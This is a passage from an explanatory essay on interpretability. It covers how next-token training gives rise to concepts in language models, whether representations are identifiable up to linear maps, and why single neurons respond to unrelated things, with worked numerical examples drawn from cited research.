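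Researchers who study a concept through the outputs therefore have to choose tokens to represent it. To examine how collapse relates to gender bias, Xu and colleagues listed 425 gender-related words. They compared BERT with three versions that other researchers had retrained to reduce bias. In all three, the alignment between class means and output weights varied less across the listed words than in the original BERT. In one version, the standard deviation of the cosine across these words fell from 0.096 to 0.070. Across the whole vocabulary, it rose from 0.056 to 0.064 in that version and fell in the other two. The outputs for the 425 words can be measured, but the researchers had to judge whether those words are a good proxy for bias.

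Some next-word targets do express a judgement about honesty. A novel may continue "'I never saw it,' he" with "lied", which is the writer's judgement of the speaker. Such passages probably help a model learn about honesty. But the novelist could have written "said", and most lies in print come without any comment. Even when the word is "lied", the label applies only to the next word, and training never compares an output with a record of which speakers were honest.

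## How do concepts that nobody labelled arise from predicting the next token?

A network trained only to predict text can develop a concept because the concept helps with prediction. Sentiment was an early example. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network with one layer of 4,096 units to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network learned from the text alone.

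The researchers then fitted linear probes to these units, using reviews that people had marked as positive or negative. They penalised large weights to push unneeded ones to zero. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), which announced the work, describes their surprise at how few units the probe used. One unit carried almost all the information about sentiment. On film reviews from IMDB, a simple threshold on that unit classified 92.30% correctly, compared with 92.88% for a probe on all 4,096 units. When the researchers fixed the unit's value while the network wrote new reviews, the reviews were mostly favourable at 1 and mostly critical at −1.

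The researchers used labels to find the unit and choose the threshold, but the unit formed without them. Sentiment probably helps with prediction because a review that opens with a complaint is likely to contain more complaints. The unit was useful only on text that resembled the training data, and OpenAI reported that the model performed worse the less a text resembled a review.

Looking at which words follow which contexts helps explain how training finds a concept that has no output of its own, since the concept's usefulness alone doesn't explain it.

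### A table of words and contexts

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, explain how categories can emerge from a table of this kind. They illustrate it with sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". A smaller version of their example has four words and six contexts, with a 1 wherever the word follows the context somewhere in the training text:

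| | moves about | uses sunlight for food | stays warm-blooded | lives in water | reproduces with pollen | reproduces with spores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| trout | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| tulip | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| fern | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The table does not contain the words "animal" or "plant". The first step in finding these categories is to centre the table by subtracting each column's average from its entries. The "moves about" column has an average of 0.5, so its entries become 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The "stays warm-blooded" column becomes 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. Centring does not change the predictions, because subtracting the same amount from every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

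The next step is a *singular value decomposition*, a standard method for splitting a table into a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern consists of one number per word (the list u), one number per context (the list v) and an overall strength σ, called the singular value. Multiplying the three together and adding up the patterns gives back the centred table:

S̃ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ

The strongest pattern in this table has a singular value of σ₁ = √3, or about 1.73. Its numbers for dog, trout, tulip and fern are 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, so it separates the animals from the plants. The other two patterns both have a singular value of 1. One contrasts dog with trout and the other contrasts tulip with fern.

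The strongest pattern also separates the animal contexts from the plant contexts. "Moves about" gets 0.58, while "stays warm-blooded" and "lives in water" both get 0.29. The three plant contexts get the same numbers with a minus sign. "Stays warm-blooded" and "lives in water" have no next word in common, but their scores have the same sign because dog follows the first, trout follows the second, and both words follow "moves about".

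A language model never builds such a table. Each logit is a dot product of output weights and an activation, so training has to find two sets of vectors whose products fit the data. During training, the gap between the logits of words that follow a context and those that never do keeps growing, as with "giraffe" after "Once upon a time". In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which training can choose every activation freely. They found that this growing part comes to dominate the logits and depends only on which words ever follow each context. The output weights and activations line up with the singular vectors of this part.

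The centred table approximates this growing part well. The researchers proved this for symmetric cases and checked it by experiment in others. Each pattern therefore becomes a direction in activation space, and projecting a context's activation onto it gives a number proportional to the context's entry in v. In the example, the output weights for "dog" would end up at 94 degrees to those for "trout" and 118 degrees to those for "tulip". The model would have a direction for animals versus plants, although it was trained only to predict the next word.

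### Broad distinctions come first

The singular values also help to predict the order in which a model learns these patterns. Let s be the strength with which the logits express a pattern at time t. If training uses a squared-error loss and starts from very small values, the strength follows

ds/dt = 2s(σ − s)

The factor s appears because a logit is the product of activations and output weights, so changing either has little effect while the other is close to zero. Growth is therefore slow at first, then exponential at a rate of 2σ, and levels off as s approaches σ.

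If all three patterns start at a strength of 0.0001, the contrast between animals and plants reaches half its final strength at time 2.8, and the two finer contrasts reach half of theirs at 4.6. At time 3.5, the first is 91% complete and the others are 10% complete, so the model clearly separates a dog from a tulip but barely separates it from a trout. As the starting strength approaches zero, each transition becomes a sudden jump at a time proportional to 1/σ.

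Zhao and Thrampoulidis took this result from an earlier analysis of simple linear networks, and it covers only the squared-error loss. They saw the same order with cross-entropy but could not prove it. When they trained a two-layer network on their full set of plants and animals, it learned the broad sets of animals and plants by the 20th pass through the data. It learned narrower sets, such as organisms that live in water, between the 40th and 200th passes.

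Their theory assumes that an activation has at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, which is not true of current language models. They suspect that a smaller model keeps the patterns with the largest singular values, but have checked this only on one small artificial dataset.

Real text is also less tidy than the example. The researchers built tables from TinyStories and from Wikipedia articles, each with 1,000 tokens and 10,000 contexts, and found that a single pattern seldom matched anything a person would name, though combinations of patterns did so more often. In TinyStories, words with positive values on the first two patterns were mostly verbs, and the third pattern separated past from present tense. Other combinations corresponded to proper names, months and numbers. The researchers named each group by reading its 40 most typical words, and many combinations had no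 clear meaning. The theory therefore gives a good reason to expect words with similar uses to have similar vectors, but a weaker one to expect a separate direction for each human concept.

### When every context is unique

In the small table, "moves about" and "uses sunlight for food" each have two possible next words. Without those two columns, every context has exactly one next word and all three singular values equal 1. No distinction is then stronger than another, and "dog" is as far from "trout" as from "tulip", which is the equal spacing of neural collapse. This is a problem for the theory because long contexts almost never repeat, so most of a language model's training positions also have only one next word, which seems to leave nothing for contexts to share.

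In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao and colleagues studied this problem with the artificial language of colours and shapes described earlier. A typical input was "768, dark red, small circle", with the target "red circle". Each input began with a different identification number, so every context was unique. The eight targets combined two colours with four shapes. Each colour and shape came in three variants, such as dark, medium and light red, so the inputs never contained plain "red".

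The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, in a range of sizes. During training, they measured how similar the activations were for every pair of inputs. They compared these similarities with two predictions, one based on how many attributes the two inputs shared and the other based only on whether their targets were identical.

After about 30 passes through the data, the activations in the largest model clearly followed the first prediction. In some models the correlation with it was close to 1, meaning that shared colour and shape accounted for nearly all the structure in the activations. The grouping remained when the researchers left out all pairs with the same target, so it wasn't just red circles clustering with other red circles. It had weakened by the 10,000th pass. Larger models showed both the grouping and the later move towards equal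 spacing more strongly, which suggests that the early grouping was not caused by too few dimensions.

A simpler network, which adds up one vector per input item and rescales the total to length 1, goes through the same two stages. Its first training step shows where the grouping comes from. At the start, each of the eight targets has a probability of about 1/8. Among four inputs that contain "dark red", one for each shape, the input whose target is "red circle" gives a loss slope of 1/8 − 1 = −7/8 with respect to the "red circle" logit. The other three give 1/8 each, so the four slopes add up to −1/2. The total is also −1/2 for each of the other red targets, and it is 4 × 1/8 = 1/2 for each blue target.

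Training therefore moves the vector for "dark red" towards the output weights of all four red targets and away from those of the blue ones. It moves the vector for "light red" in the same direction, so the two vectors become more alike even though the phrases never occur in the same input. In this language, only parts of contexts repeat, and these shared parts connect the contexts much as "moves about" connected dog and trout.

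Zhao and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the first step favours this grouping. They also proved that the simplified network reaches its lowest possible loss only with equal spacing, which explains why the grouping doesn't last. Without the rescaling, the network kept the grouping by attributes to the end.

Two further languages were closer to real ones. In one, each sentence had a subject, a verb and an object, and the categories of the subject and verb (ten of each) together determined the category of the object. Some verb categories were far more common than others, as in natural language. Grouping by category again appeared early and then weakened, though traces of it remained. The other language had nested phrases, and the category of the last word depended on an earlier word, not necessarily the nearest, that was determined by the sentence's tree structure. Grouping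 peaked later in this language, and the narrowest models kept much of it to the end of training.

It is unclear how far these results apply to real language models. As the researchers point out, the networks went through the same small datasets thousands of times, whereas a language model sees mostly new text. Pretraining may end while grouping by meaning is still strong, but they leave this for future work. The first few tokens of a text may also matter more than their number suggests, because categories learned from short, recurring contexts might carry over to longer ones. The experiments can't test this, because the networks made only one prediction per input, at the end.

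### Properties that do not affect the next token

Colour and shape determined the target in those experiments, so encoding them helped the networks predict it. But encoding a speaker's honesty often doesn't help a model predict the next token. After "The car was", for example, a truthful witness and a lying one may be equally likely to continue with "red".

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain how this can happen. A transformer uses the same weights at every position in a text, and a step called attention lets later positions draw on the activations at earlier ones. Training adjusts the weights by following the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to every weight. For any chosen activation, the researchers split this gradient into three parts:

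- *Direct learning* comes from the error on the very next token and passes through the chosen activation.
- *Pre-caching* comes from errors on later tokens and reaches the chosen activation through attention.
- *Circuit sharing* comes from everything that bypasses the chosen activation. It can still change that activation because it changes weights that all positions use.

One can separate the three parts of the gradient by blocking it at the chosen activation and recalculating. What remains is circuit sharing, and the rest is direct learning or pre-caching, depending on which token's error it came from. The three parts always add up to the whole gradient.

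In the witness's case, direct learning does not train the model to encode honesty after "The car was", but pre-caching and circuit sharing can. In pre-caching, if the text reports fifty words later that the witness went to prison for perjury, the error in predicting that passage can propagate back through attention and train the model to record the lie earlier. In circuit sharing, if honesty helps to predict the next word in many other texts, as when "lied" follows "he", the weights that compute honesty in those texts also operate here.

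Experiments on two artificial tasks tested these ideas. In one, a sequence starts with random tokens and continues with copies of whichever token was most frequent in the random part. During the random part, tracking the most frequent token so far doesn't immediately help a network, because it doesn't help predict the next token. The other task is harder because the second half consists of tokens that most often came after "A" in the first half. A network can solve it by marking every token that follows an "A" and then counting the marked tokens, but the marks themselves don't help predict the next token.

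After ordinary training, probes could read these properties from the networks during the random part. Blocking gradients between positions then removed pre-caching, and using separate weights for the two halves removed circuit sharing. The probes did worst with both removed, and restoring either one improved them. Without pre-caching, the networks couldn't learn the harder task, because nothing in training rewarded the marks that the second step depends on.

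### Useful and useless squares in Othello

Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing tiles on 64 squares, provides a larger test with a known right answer. OthelloGPT is a transformer trained on written records of games to predict legal moves. The records don't show the board, but linear probes can recover from the model's activations which squares are empty and which hold tiles of each colour.

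At any point in a game, there are some squares where changing the tile would not affect which moves are legal next, so a perfect predictor of the next move could ignore them. Rofin and colleagues trained their own network on randomly generated games and compared these useless squares with the useful ones. Probes read the useful squares more accurately at every layer, and the gap was larger in deeper layers.

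To find out why, the researchers trained the network twice, with the same starting weights and the same order of games. From the first run they obtained the finished network and a probe direction w for each square. During the second run they tracked the mismatch between the current reading and the final one:

R = ½(w·h_now − w·h_final)²

At each step they calculated how much each part of the gradient reduced this mismatch, then added up the results over the whole of training. They call the total the *influence* of that part. A positive influence means that it moved the reading towards its final value. The 95% confidence intervals were:

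| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless squares, the interval for direct learning includes zero, as expected. Pre-caching and circuit sharing both have a positive influence, and circuit sharing seems to contribute more. A square that is useless now was often useful at another point in the game or in another game, and the same weights handle all these cases. The combined influence is still clearly lower than for useful squares. This helps explain why other researchers found the network's record of the board unreliable, especially for pairs of boards that allow the same moves.

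The researchers did not study honesty, but the Othello result suggests that a model could encode a speaker's honesty even where honesty doesn't affect the next token, though probably less reliably than where it does. A probe trained on passages where honesty affects the next few words might therefore do worse on passages where it doesn't.

Results from ordinary text are less detailed. On TinyStories, small networks trained without pre-caching had an average loss of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for normal training. The normal networks therefore gave the correct token a little over twice the probability, on geometric average. But probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about equally well on both, so simple grammar doesn't seem to need pre-caching. Pre-caching did contribute to the representation of a token's position within the whole story, an exception among the properties studied.

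Retraining a large model to measure influence would take too much compute, so Rofin and colleagues used an approximation for Gemma 2, a Google language model with two billion parameters. They removed one feature at a time from the activations and compared the effect on later predictions with the effect on the next one. Features with an unusually high or low ratio between the two effects were more often related to programming code and other formal text. The approximation describes only the finished model and models very close to it, so it can't show which part of the gradient produced a feature.

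### Tracking a concept during pretraining

If these accounts are right, the next-token loss should act on some concepts earlier than on others. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) looked for this in two Pythia models, with 410 million and one billion parameters. They examined 19 checkpoints between step 1 and step 143,000 of pretraining.

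They chose 12 concepts for which labels or exact counts exist. Five were statistics about how common words and short phrases are. Four concerned grammar, such as a word's part of speech, and three concerned meaning, such as whether a word names a person or a place. For each concept, layer and checkpoint, they fitted a linear probe and took the directions it used. They also calculated g, the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the activation, at several thousand positions in Wikipedia text. This gradient shows which changes to the activation would affect the loss most. The share of it that lies along the probe's directions is

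π = Σ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ‖g‖²

where the columns of U are the probe's directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. A set of k random directions in a space of d dimensions would get a share of k/d on average. The researchers divided π by this baseline and took the logarithm to base 2. They then did the same for a control probe, trained on labels assigned to words at random, and subtracted the result. They call the difference *Concept Energy*.

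Suppose activations have 2,000 dimensions and a part-of-speech probe uses 10 directions, so the baseline is 0.5%. If 4% of the gradient lies along those directions, the share is eight times the baseline, and the base-2 logarithm of that ratio is 3. If the control probe's share is 1%, or twice the baseline, its logarithm is 1. The Concept Energy is the difference, 2, so the loss is four times as sensitive along the part-of-speech directions as along those for meaningless labels.

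Concept Energy stayed near zero for the first 32 steps, when only 59% of the measurements in the larger model were positive. From step 64 onwards, 90% were. The researchers then compared when Concept Energy first clearly peaked with when the probe's accuracy, relative to the control probe, rose most steeply. In the smaller model, the peak came first for 11 of the 12 concepts. In the larger model, it came first for nine, at about the same time for two and slightly later for part of speech.

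This order depends heavily on the choice of peak. With the highest peak instead of the first, energy came first for eight concepts in the smaller model and seven in the larger. With the point at which half of the total positive energy had accumulated, energy came first for only four concepts in each model. About 45% of the curves had more than one peak, and some rose again long after the probe's accuracy had levelled off. The evidence suggests that the loss is often sensitive to a concept before a probe can detect it accurately, but can remain sensitive for much of training.

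The researchers also fitted a probe to the smaller model to predict whether the coming verb would be singular or plural, and separately measured how well the model distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Concept Energy peaked at around step 357 and the probe improved fastest at around step 297, which the researchers count as a tie because checkpoints are far apart at that stage. The model's ability to distinguish the sentences improved fastest at around step 1,414. For this concept, at least, a probe could detect the information well before it had its largest effect on behaviour.

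Concept Energy measures how sensitive the loss is to changes along a set of directions. Because the formula squares the gradient, the result is the same whether training is strengthening or weakening the concept. Wang and colleagues warn against treating a high value as evidence that the model uses the concept, since a probe's directions can also capture properties that merely occur alongside the labelled concept.

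## Does next-token training determine which direction carries which concept?

Next-token training determines a model's predictions but not which direction carries which concept. The loss depends only on the probabilities the model gives to the next token, and two models can give identical probabilities while having different activations. The concept of honesty may then lie along one direction in the first model and another in the second, and no text could show that either is correct.

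Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data would leave only one possible value for it. For representations, the question is whether two models that make the same predictions must have the same activations, or at least activations that differ only by a simple conversion rule.

### Changing the activations but not the predictions

A language model computes its logits as z = Wh. Take any invertible matrix A, meaning one whose effect another matrix, A⁻¹, can undo. Replace every activation h with Ah and the output weights W with WA⁻¹. The logits are then

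(WA⁻¹)(Ah) = W(A⁻¹A)h = Wh

so every logit, every probability and the loss on every text stay the same.

Suppose the two-neuron layer carries honesty along (1, 0) and politeness along (0, 1). A text with activation (3, 1) then has an honesty of 3 and a politeness of 1. Let A have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so that A⁻¹ has the rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). A turns an activation (a, b) into (a + b, b). The honesty direction stays at (1, 0), but the politeness direction becomes (1, 1), and the angle between them shrinks from 90 to 45 degrees. Before the change, a token with output weights (2, 1) had a logit of 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. Its new weights are (2, −1) and the text's new activation is (4, 1), so the logit is still 2 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 7.

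The old honesty probe, with weights (1, 0), no longer works, because it gives a 4 to both the text and a second text with an honesty of 1 and a politeness of 3. A probe with weights (1, −1) gives them 3 and 1, as before. In general, a probe's weights w must change to (A⁻¹)ᵀw. In this example, the politeness direction and the honesty probe change, while the honesty direction and the politeness probe, (0, 1), stay the same.

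A linear probe fitted without a penalty on large weights can therefore decode either concept equally well before and after the change. Parallel directions remain parallel, and adding a concept's direction to the activations still has the same effect on the logits. Angles, lengths and distances do change. For example, the cosine between the two texts' activations rises from 0.60 to 0.92. Anyone who inferred from the 45-degree angle that the model represents politeness as a kind of honesty would be relying on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

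### When a linear map is the only difference

Under some conditions, two models with the same predictions can differ only by such a matrix. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, credit this result to Roeder, Metz and Kingma, and the proof is short. Choose a reference token, say "the". The ratio between the probabilities of any token c and "the" depends only on the difference between their logits. If the two models agree, then for every text x

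(w_c − w_the)·h(x) = (w′_c − w′_the)·h′(x)

where the primes mark the second model. Now choose d tokens, as many as the activation has dimensions, and stack their difference vectors as the rows of a square matrix, L for the first model and L′ for the second. This gives Lh(x) = L′h′(x), and if L is invertible,

h(x) = L⁻¹L′h′(x)

The matrix L⁻¹L′ is the same for every text, so one linear map converts all the activations of one model into those of the other.

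The proof assumes that the models have the same vocabulary and the same number of dimensions, d, and give exactly the same probabilities for every text. It also assumes *diversity*, meaning that the activations span all d dimensions, as do the differences between output weights. A language model usually has many more tokens than dimensions, so the condition on the weights is easy to meet.

Marconato and colleagues also covered models that lack diversity or differ in size. They proved that any two models with identical predictions match, up to a linear map, in the part of the activation that affects predictions, and that the rest can differ in any way. For example, a third neuron might have the same output weight for every token. Its value would then add the same amount to every logit, which the softmax cancels. One model could store a speaker's honesty in that neuron, while another with identical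 predictions could hold noise there.

### Properties shared by all equivalent models or by none

Some linear properties depend only on a model's predictions, so if one model has them, every model that makes the same predictions does too. For example, the difference between the output weights of "easy" and "easiest" may be parallel to the difference between those of "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues show that, in the part of the space that affects predictions, these differences are parallel exactly when the log of the first pair's probability ratio is the same multiple of the log of the second pair's in every context. If the multiple is 1, then wherever "easy" is eight times as likely as "easiest", "lucky" is eight times as likely as "luckiest".

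Their result on probes is similar. When a text is followed by the question "Is the text written in English?", a model assigns probabilities to "yes" and "no". In some models, a linear probe on the activation from before the question can reproduce these probabilities. If this follows from a linear relation between the activations before and after the question, and the relation involves only the part of the activation that affects predictions, then such a probe exists for all equivalent models.

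For honesty, the appended question would be something like "Is the speaker honest?", and the probe would reproduce the model's answer. A model that answered "yes" for every confident liar could still have this property, and so could all models equivalent to it. The theorem also doesn't show that any model has the property. The theorem doesn't depend on meaning either, since the differences between random strings could be parallel for the same reason.

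### Can training recover the concepts behind a text?

The theorems so far compare models with each other. They concern what Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, call *statistical* identifiability, which means that retraining gives the same representation, up to some simple map. *Structural* identifiability requires the representation to match the hidden factors that produced the data. Without it, a direction thought to represent honesty could appear in every retrained model and still track something else.

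*I Predict Therefore I Am* aims at the structural kind. It assumes that hidden concepts with discrete values, such as topic or tone, generate both the text so far and the next token. Under further conditions, a trained model's activation is approximately

h(x) ≈ Aℓ(x) + b

where ℓ(x) lists the log-probabilities of every combination of concept values given the text. If honesty were the only concept and the text made it 90% likely, the list would be (−0.11, −2.30). The difference, 2.20, is the logit of 0.9, so a linear probe that could extract it would give the right probability.

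This would explain why linear probes work, but it doesn't determine which direction represents honesty, because A depends on the model's own output weights. A may also not be invertible. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have over a million combinations, far more than an activation has dimensions, so some distinctions may be lost.

The theorem's conditions are demanding for real text:

- The next token may depend on the earlier text only through the concepts. After "My code is 4821. I repeat, my code is", it depends on the exact digits, so the digits would have to count as concepts.
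- The text and the next token together must almost determine every concept. "The car was red" leaves the speaker's honesty wide open.
- There must be a diverse set of tokens, one more than the activation has dimensions, for which learning which one came next barely changes the probabilities of the concepts. "Lied" would be a poor member of this set. Given the text, swapping one of these tokens for another must also change the log-probabilities very little.

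The third condition is an awkward one, because A is built from the same differences between tokens that the condition requires to be small.

The evidence from real models is indirect, since nobody can list all the concepts behind a text. The researchers took 27 pairs that each differed in one concept, and compared the differences in activations with the weights of probes for the same concepts. In LLaMA-2 and Pythia models, each probe lined up with its own concept's difference and not with the others, as the theory predicts. This supports the theory only weakly, because the researchers trained the probes on the same pairs that supplied the differences, and unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions tend to be almost perpendicular anyway.

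### Models that only nearly agree

Two separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions, and the theorems' conclusions can fail badly when predictions are only close. Suppose one model gives "giraffe" a probability of one in a million after "Once upon a time" and another gives it one in a trillion. Replacing the first model's probabilities with the second's would raise the average loss by only about 0.00001, but the logits for "giraffe" differ by almost 14 relative to the other tokens. Longer training may not close such gaps, because the logit of a token that never follows a context keeps falling.

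*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) takes two models that agree on the most likely token in each context and scales up their output weights. Both models' probabilities for that token approach 1, so their predictions become almost identical, yet no linear map brings their activations close together.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, proved that closeness does carry over if one measures it by logits. They also derived a guarantee from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If no token's probability falls below τ, the average squared distance between the two models' centred logits is at most

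4(ln τ)²/τ × KL

If τ is one in a million, a divergence of 0.001 guarantees only that this squared distance is below about 760,000, a bound too loose to be useful in practice.

They then trained "student" networks to copy a "teacher" that classified pictures of birds and also encoded attributes such as crest colour. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities named the birds at least as accurately as the teacher, but linear probes on them identified the attribute barely more often than chance (about 3%). Probes were far more accurate on students trained to match the logits. Nearly matching a teacher's labels therefore does not guarantee that a concept remains decodable. However, the students trained on probabilities matched the teacher's probabilities less closely than the students trained on logits did, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tiny probabilities. The experiments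 used artificial data and images, not language models.

*Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) gives a more hopeful result. If a model satisfies certain regularity conditions, accurate prediction forces tokens that occur in similar contexts to have nearby output weights. The conditions matter because multiplying the weights by an invertible matrix can change the distances between them without changing which contexts the tokens occur in. The bound also has an error term, √(ε/p), where ε is the prediction error and p is the probability of the rarer token. When p is as small as ε, this term reaches 1 and the bound is uninformative. The average token in a vocabulary of 30,000 has a probability of about 0.00003, so prediction would have to be extremely accurate, with ε below that probability, for the bound to be informative.

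### What narrows the choice

Trained models seem to have more regular geometry than they need to make the same predictions. Marconato and colleagues point out that researchers often see parallel differences in plots of whole activations, although equivalent models need to share them only in the part of the activations that affects predictions. They suggest that the model may satisfy the diversity condition, or that the training algorithm or architecture may favour certain solutions, but they did not test either explanation. The singular-vector account in the previous section is a theory of such a bias, and there are also simple reasons to expect one.

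*Weight decay*, a penalty on the squares of the weights, penalizes some equivalent models more than others. Take two contexts with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two tokens with output weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). The squares of all these numbers add up to 4. Applying A changes the activations to (1, 0) and (1, 1) and the weights to (1, −1) and (0, 1), which raises the total to 6. A rotation would leave it at 4. A penalty on both activations and weights would therefore rule out this A but not any rotation. Real weight decay applies only to weights, so its effect on activations is less direct.

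Architecture can impose a similar limit. Many language models rescale each activation to a fixed length just before the output. The change with A would give the two activations different lengths, 1 and 1.41, which such a model can't produce. A rotation preserves length, so this limit doesn't rule it out.

Even a rotation can change the computation inside layers that apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The only changes of coordinates that preserve the computation with ReLU are reordering the neurons and multiplying each by a positive number, which the next layer can undo.

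The training algorithm can also favour particular axes. Plain gradient descent treats rotated copies of a model alike. Adam, which many developers use for language models, adjusts the step for each weight separately. If the slopes for two weights are 1 and 0.1, Adam's first step moves both by about the same amount. If the axes were rotated by about 6 degrees so that the whole slope fell on one weight, only that weight would move.

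For earlier layers, Nelson and colleagues proved that retrained models approximately match up to rotations, reflections and shifts if their outputs are identifiable and the remaining layers roughly preserve distances. If those layers change distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, the upper limit on the mismatch is proportional to √(2L + L²). The square root is 0.14 when distances change by at most 1%, and 1.73 when they can double. The researchers say the distance condition is hard to test, though common regularisation methods push networks towards it.

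A different training objective can also narrow the choice. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) studies self-supervised networks that learn to give similar activations to two views of the same thing. In an idealised version, the objective also requires the activations to vary equally in all directions, and under certain conditions this leaves only a rotation undetermined. The paper proves that the next-token loss alone leaves any invertible linear map undetermined.

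A rotation preserves the angle between the honesty and politeness directions, but it can point the honesty direction anywhere. These influences aren't specific to honesty, so they can't determine which direction represents it.

### The same freedom in a classifier

A supervised classifier's predictions constrain its last hidden layer even less than a language model's do. In the honesty classifier, replacing h with Ah and w with (A⁻¹)ᵀw leaves the logit unchanged. The layer has 768 dimensions but the classifier has only one logit, so its predictions constrain one number per text and leave the other 767 dimensions free. A classifier with ten classes constrains at most nine dimensions, whereas BERT's 30,522 tokens can constrain all 768 up to a linear map. Neural collapse would remove much of the classifier's remaining freedom, but the layer would still be determined only up to a rotation.

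The classifier's advantage is in its output, where the labels determine what each logit should be. Suppose it has one logit for honesty and one for politeness, and the second text from the earlier example gets logits of 1 and 3. Applying A to the logits instead of the hidden layer would turn them into 4 and 3. If the annotators had marked this text "dishonest", the loss on that label would rise from 1.31 to 4.02. The same change of coordinates in the hidden layer would not raise the loss.

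Anyone who retrains the classifier can find its new honesty direction, because it is the weight vector w that produces the honesty logit. With a language model, a researcher has to find w by fitting a probe to labelled statements. If a second language model makes the same predictions and both models meet the diversity condition, the researcher can adapt the probe to the second model without any more honesty labels. To do this, the researcher runs both models on the same unlabelled texts, fits the matrix A that converts the first model's activations into the second's, and changes the probe's weights to (A⁻¹)ᵀw.

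## Why do single neurons respond to unrelated things?

If training doesn't determine which direction carries a concept, one could start by looking at individual neurons, and sometimes this works. A single unit tracked sentiment in the network trained on Amazon reviews, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) mentions neurons that detect curves in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Other neurons are harder to label because they respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. It also reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text.

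Researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated properties. One possible explanation is *superposition*, in which a layer encodes more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share neurons. People sometimes use "polysemanticity" and "superposition" interchangeably, but neurons can be polysemantic even in a layer with enough dimensions for every feature.

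Deciding that a neuron responds to unrelated things also involves some judgement. Researchers usually decide what a neuron responds to by looking at the inputs that activate it most. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites 2021 work by Bolukbasi and others, who did this for random directions and found coherent patterns about as often as for real neurons. A neuron may also track a single property that people have no word for, and so seem to respond to unrelated things.

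### Mixed neurons in a layer with room to spare

The simplest alternative to superposition is that each feature has its own direction, but the directions don't line up with the neurons. Suppose a layer with two neurons encodes "French" along (0.71, 0.71) and "negation" along (−0.71, 0.71). The second neuron has a value of 0.71 for a French text and also for an English text with a negation, so it looks polysemantic. But the two directions are at a right angle, so rotating them by 45 degrees would give each feature its own neuron.

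Functions such as ReLU act on each neuron separately, which gives features some tendency to align with individual neurons during training. Elhage and colleagues note that other parts of a transformer, including the running total that carries activations from layer to layer, have no such function. Without one, there is no reason to expect any single entry of those activations to have a clear meaning.

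Sometimes a computation calls for a mixture. A network can multiply two numbers, for example, by using the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

A network can multiply x and y by computing ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, which for 3 and 2 gives (25 − 1)/4 = 6. Neurons that compute (x + y)² respond to both x and y, so a researcher who varied one number at a time might call them polysemantic.

A layer can also use a nonlinear code. Suppose one neuron is active for French texts, and another is active when a text is French or contains a negation, but not both. A text then contains a negation exactly when one of the two neurons is active and the other isn't. The second neuron responds to what seems an odd combination of French texts without a negation and English texts with one. The layer has enough neurons to give each of the two features its own, but negation has no direction of its own in this code,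 so no linear probe could detect it reliably.

In other cases there may be no separate features to find. A network that has memorised eight names could give each a different pattern across three neurons, from 000 to 111. Only the whole pattern would identify a name, and each neuron would be active for four names that need not have anything in common.

Polysemanticity can also arise by accident during training. Shi and colleagues describe 2024 work by Lecomte and others on small networks with at least one dimension per feature. The random starting weights sometimes placed several features close to the same neuron, and noise or a penalty favouring sparse activations then kept them there.

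Finally, the next-token loss can be lower when a neuron mixes features. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty but splits its prediction evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. This neuron is polysemantic, but it isn't an example of superposition, because its activation is the same for A and B. The researchers also trained real models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons.

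### A toy model of superposition

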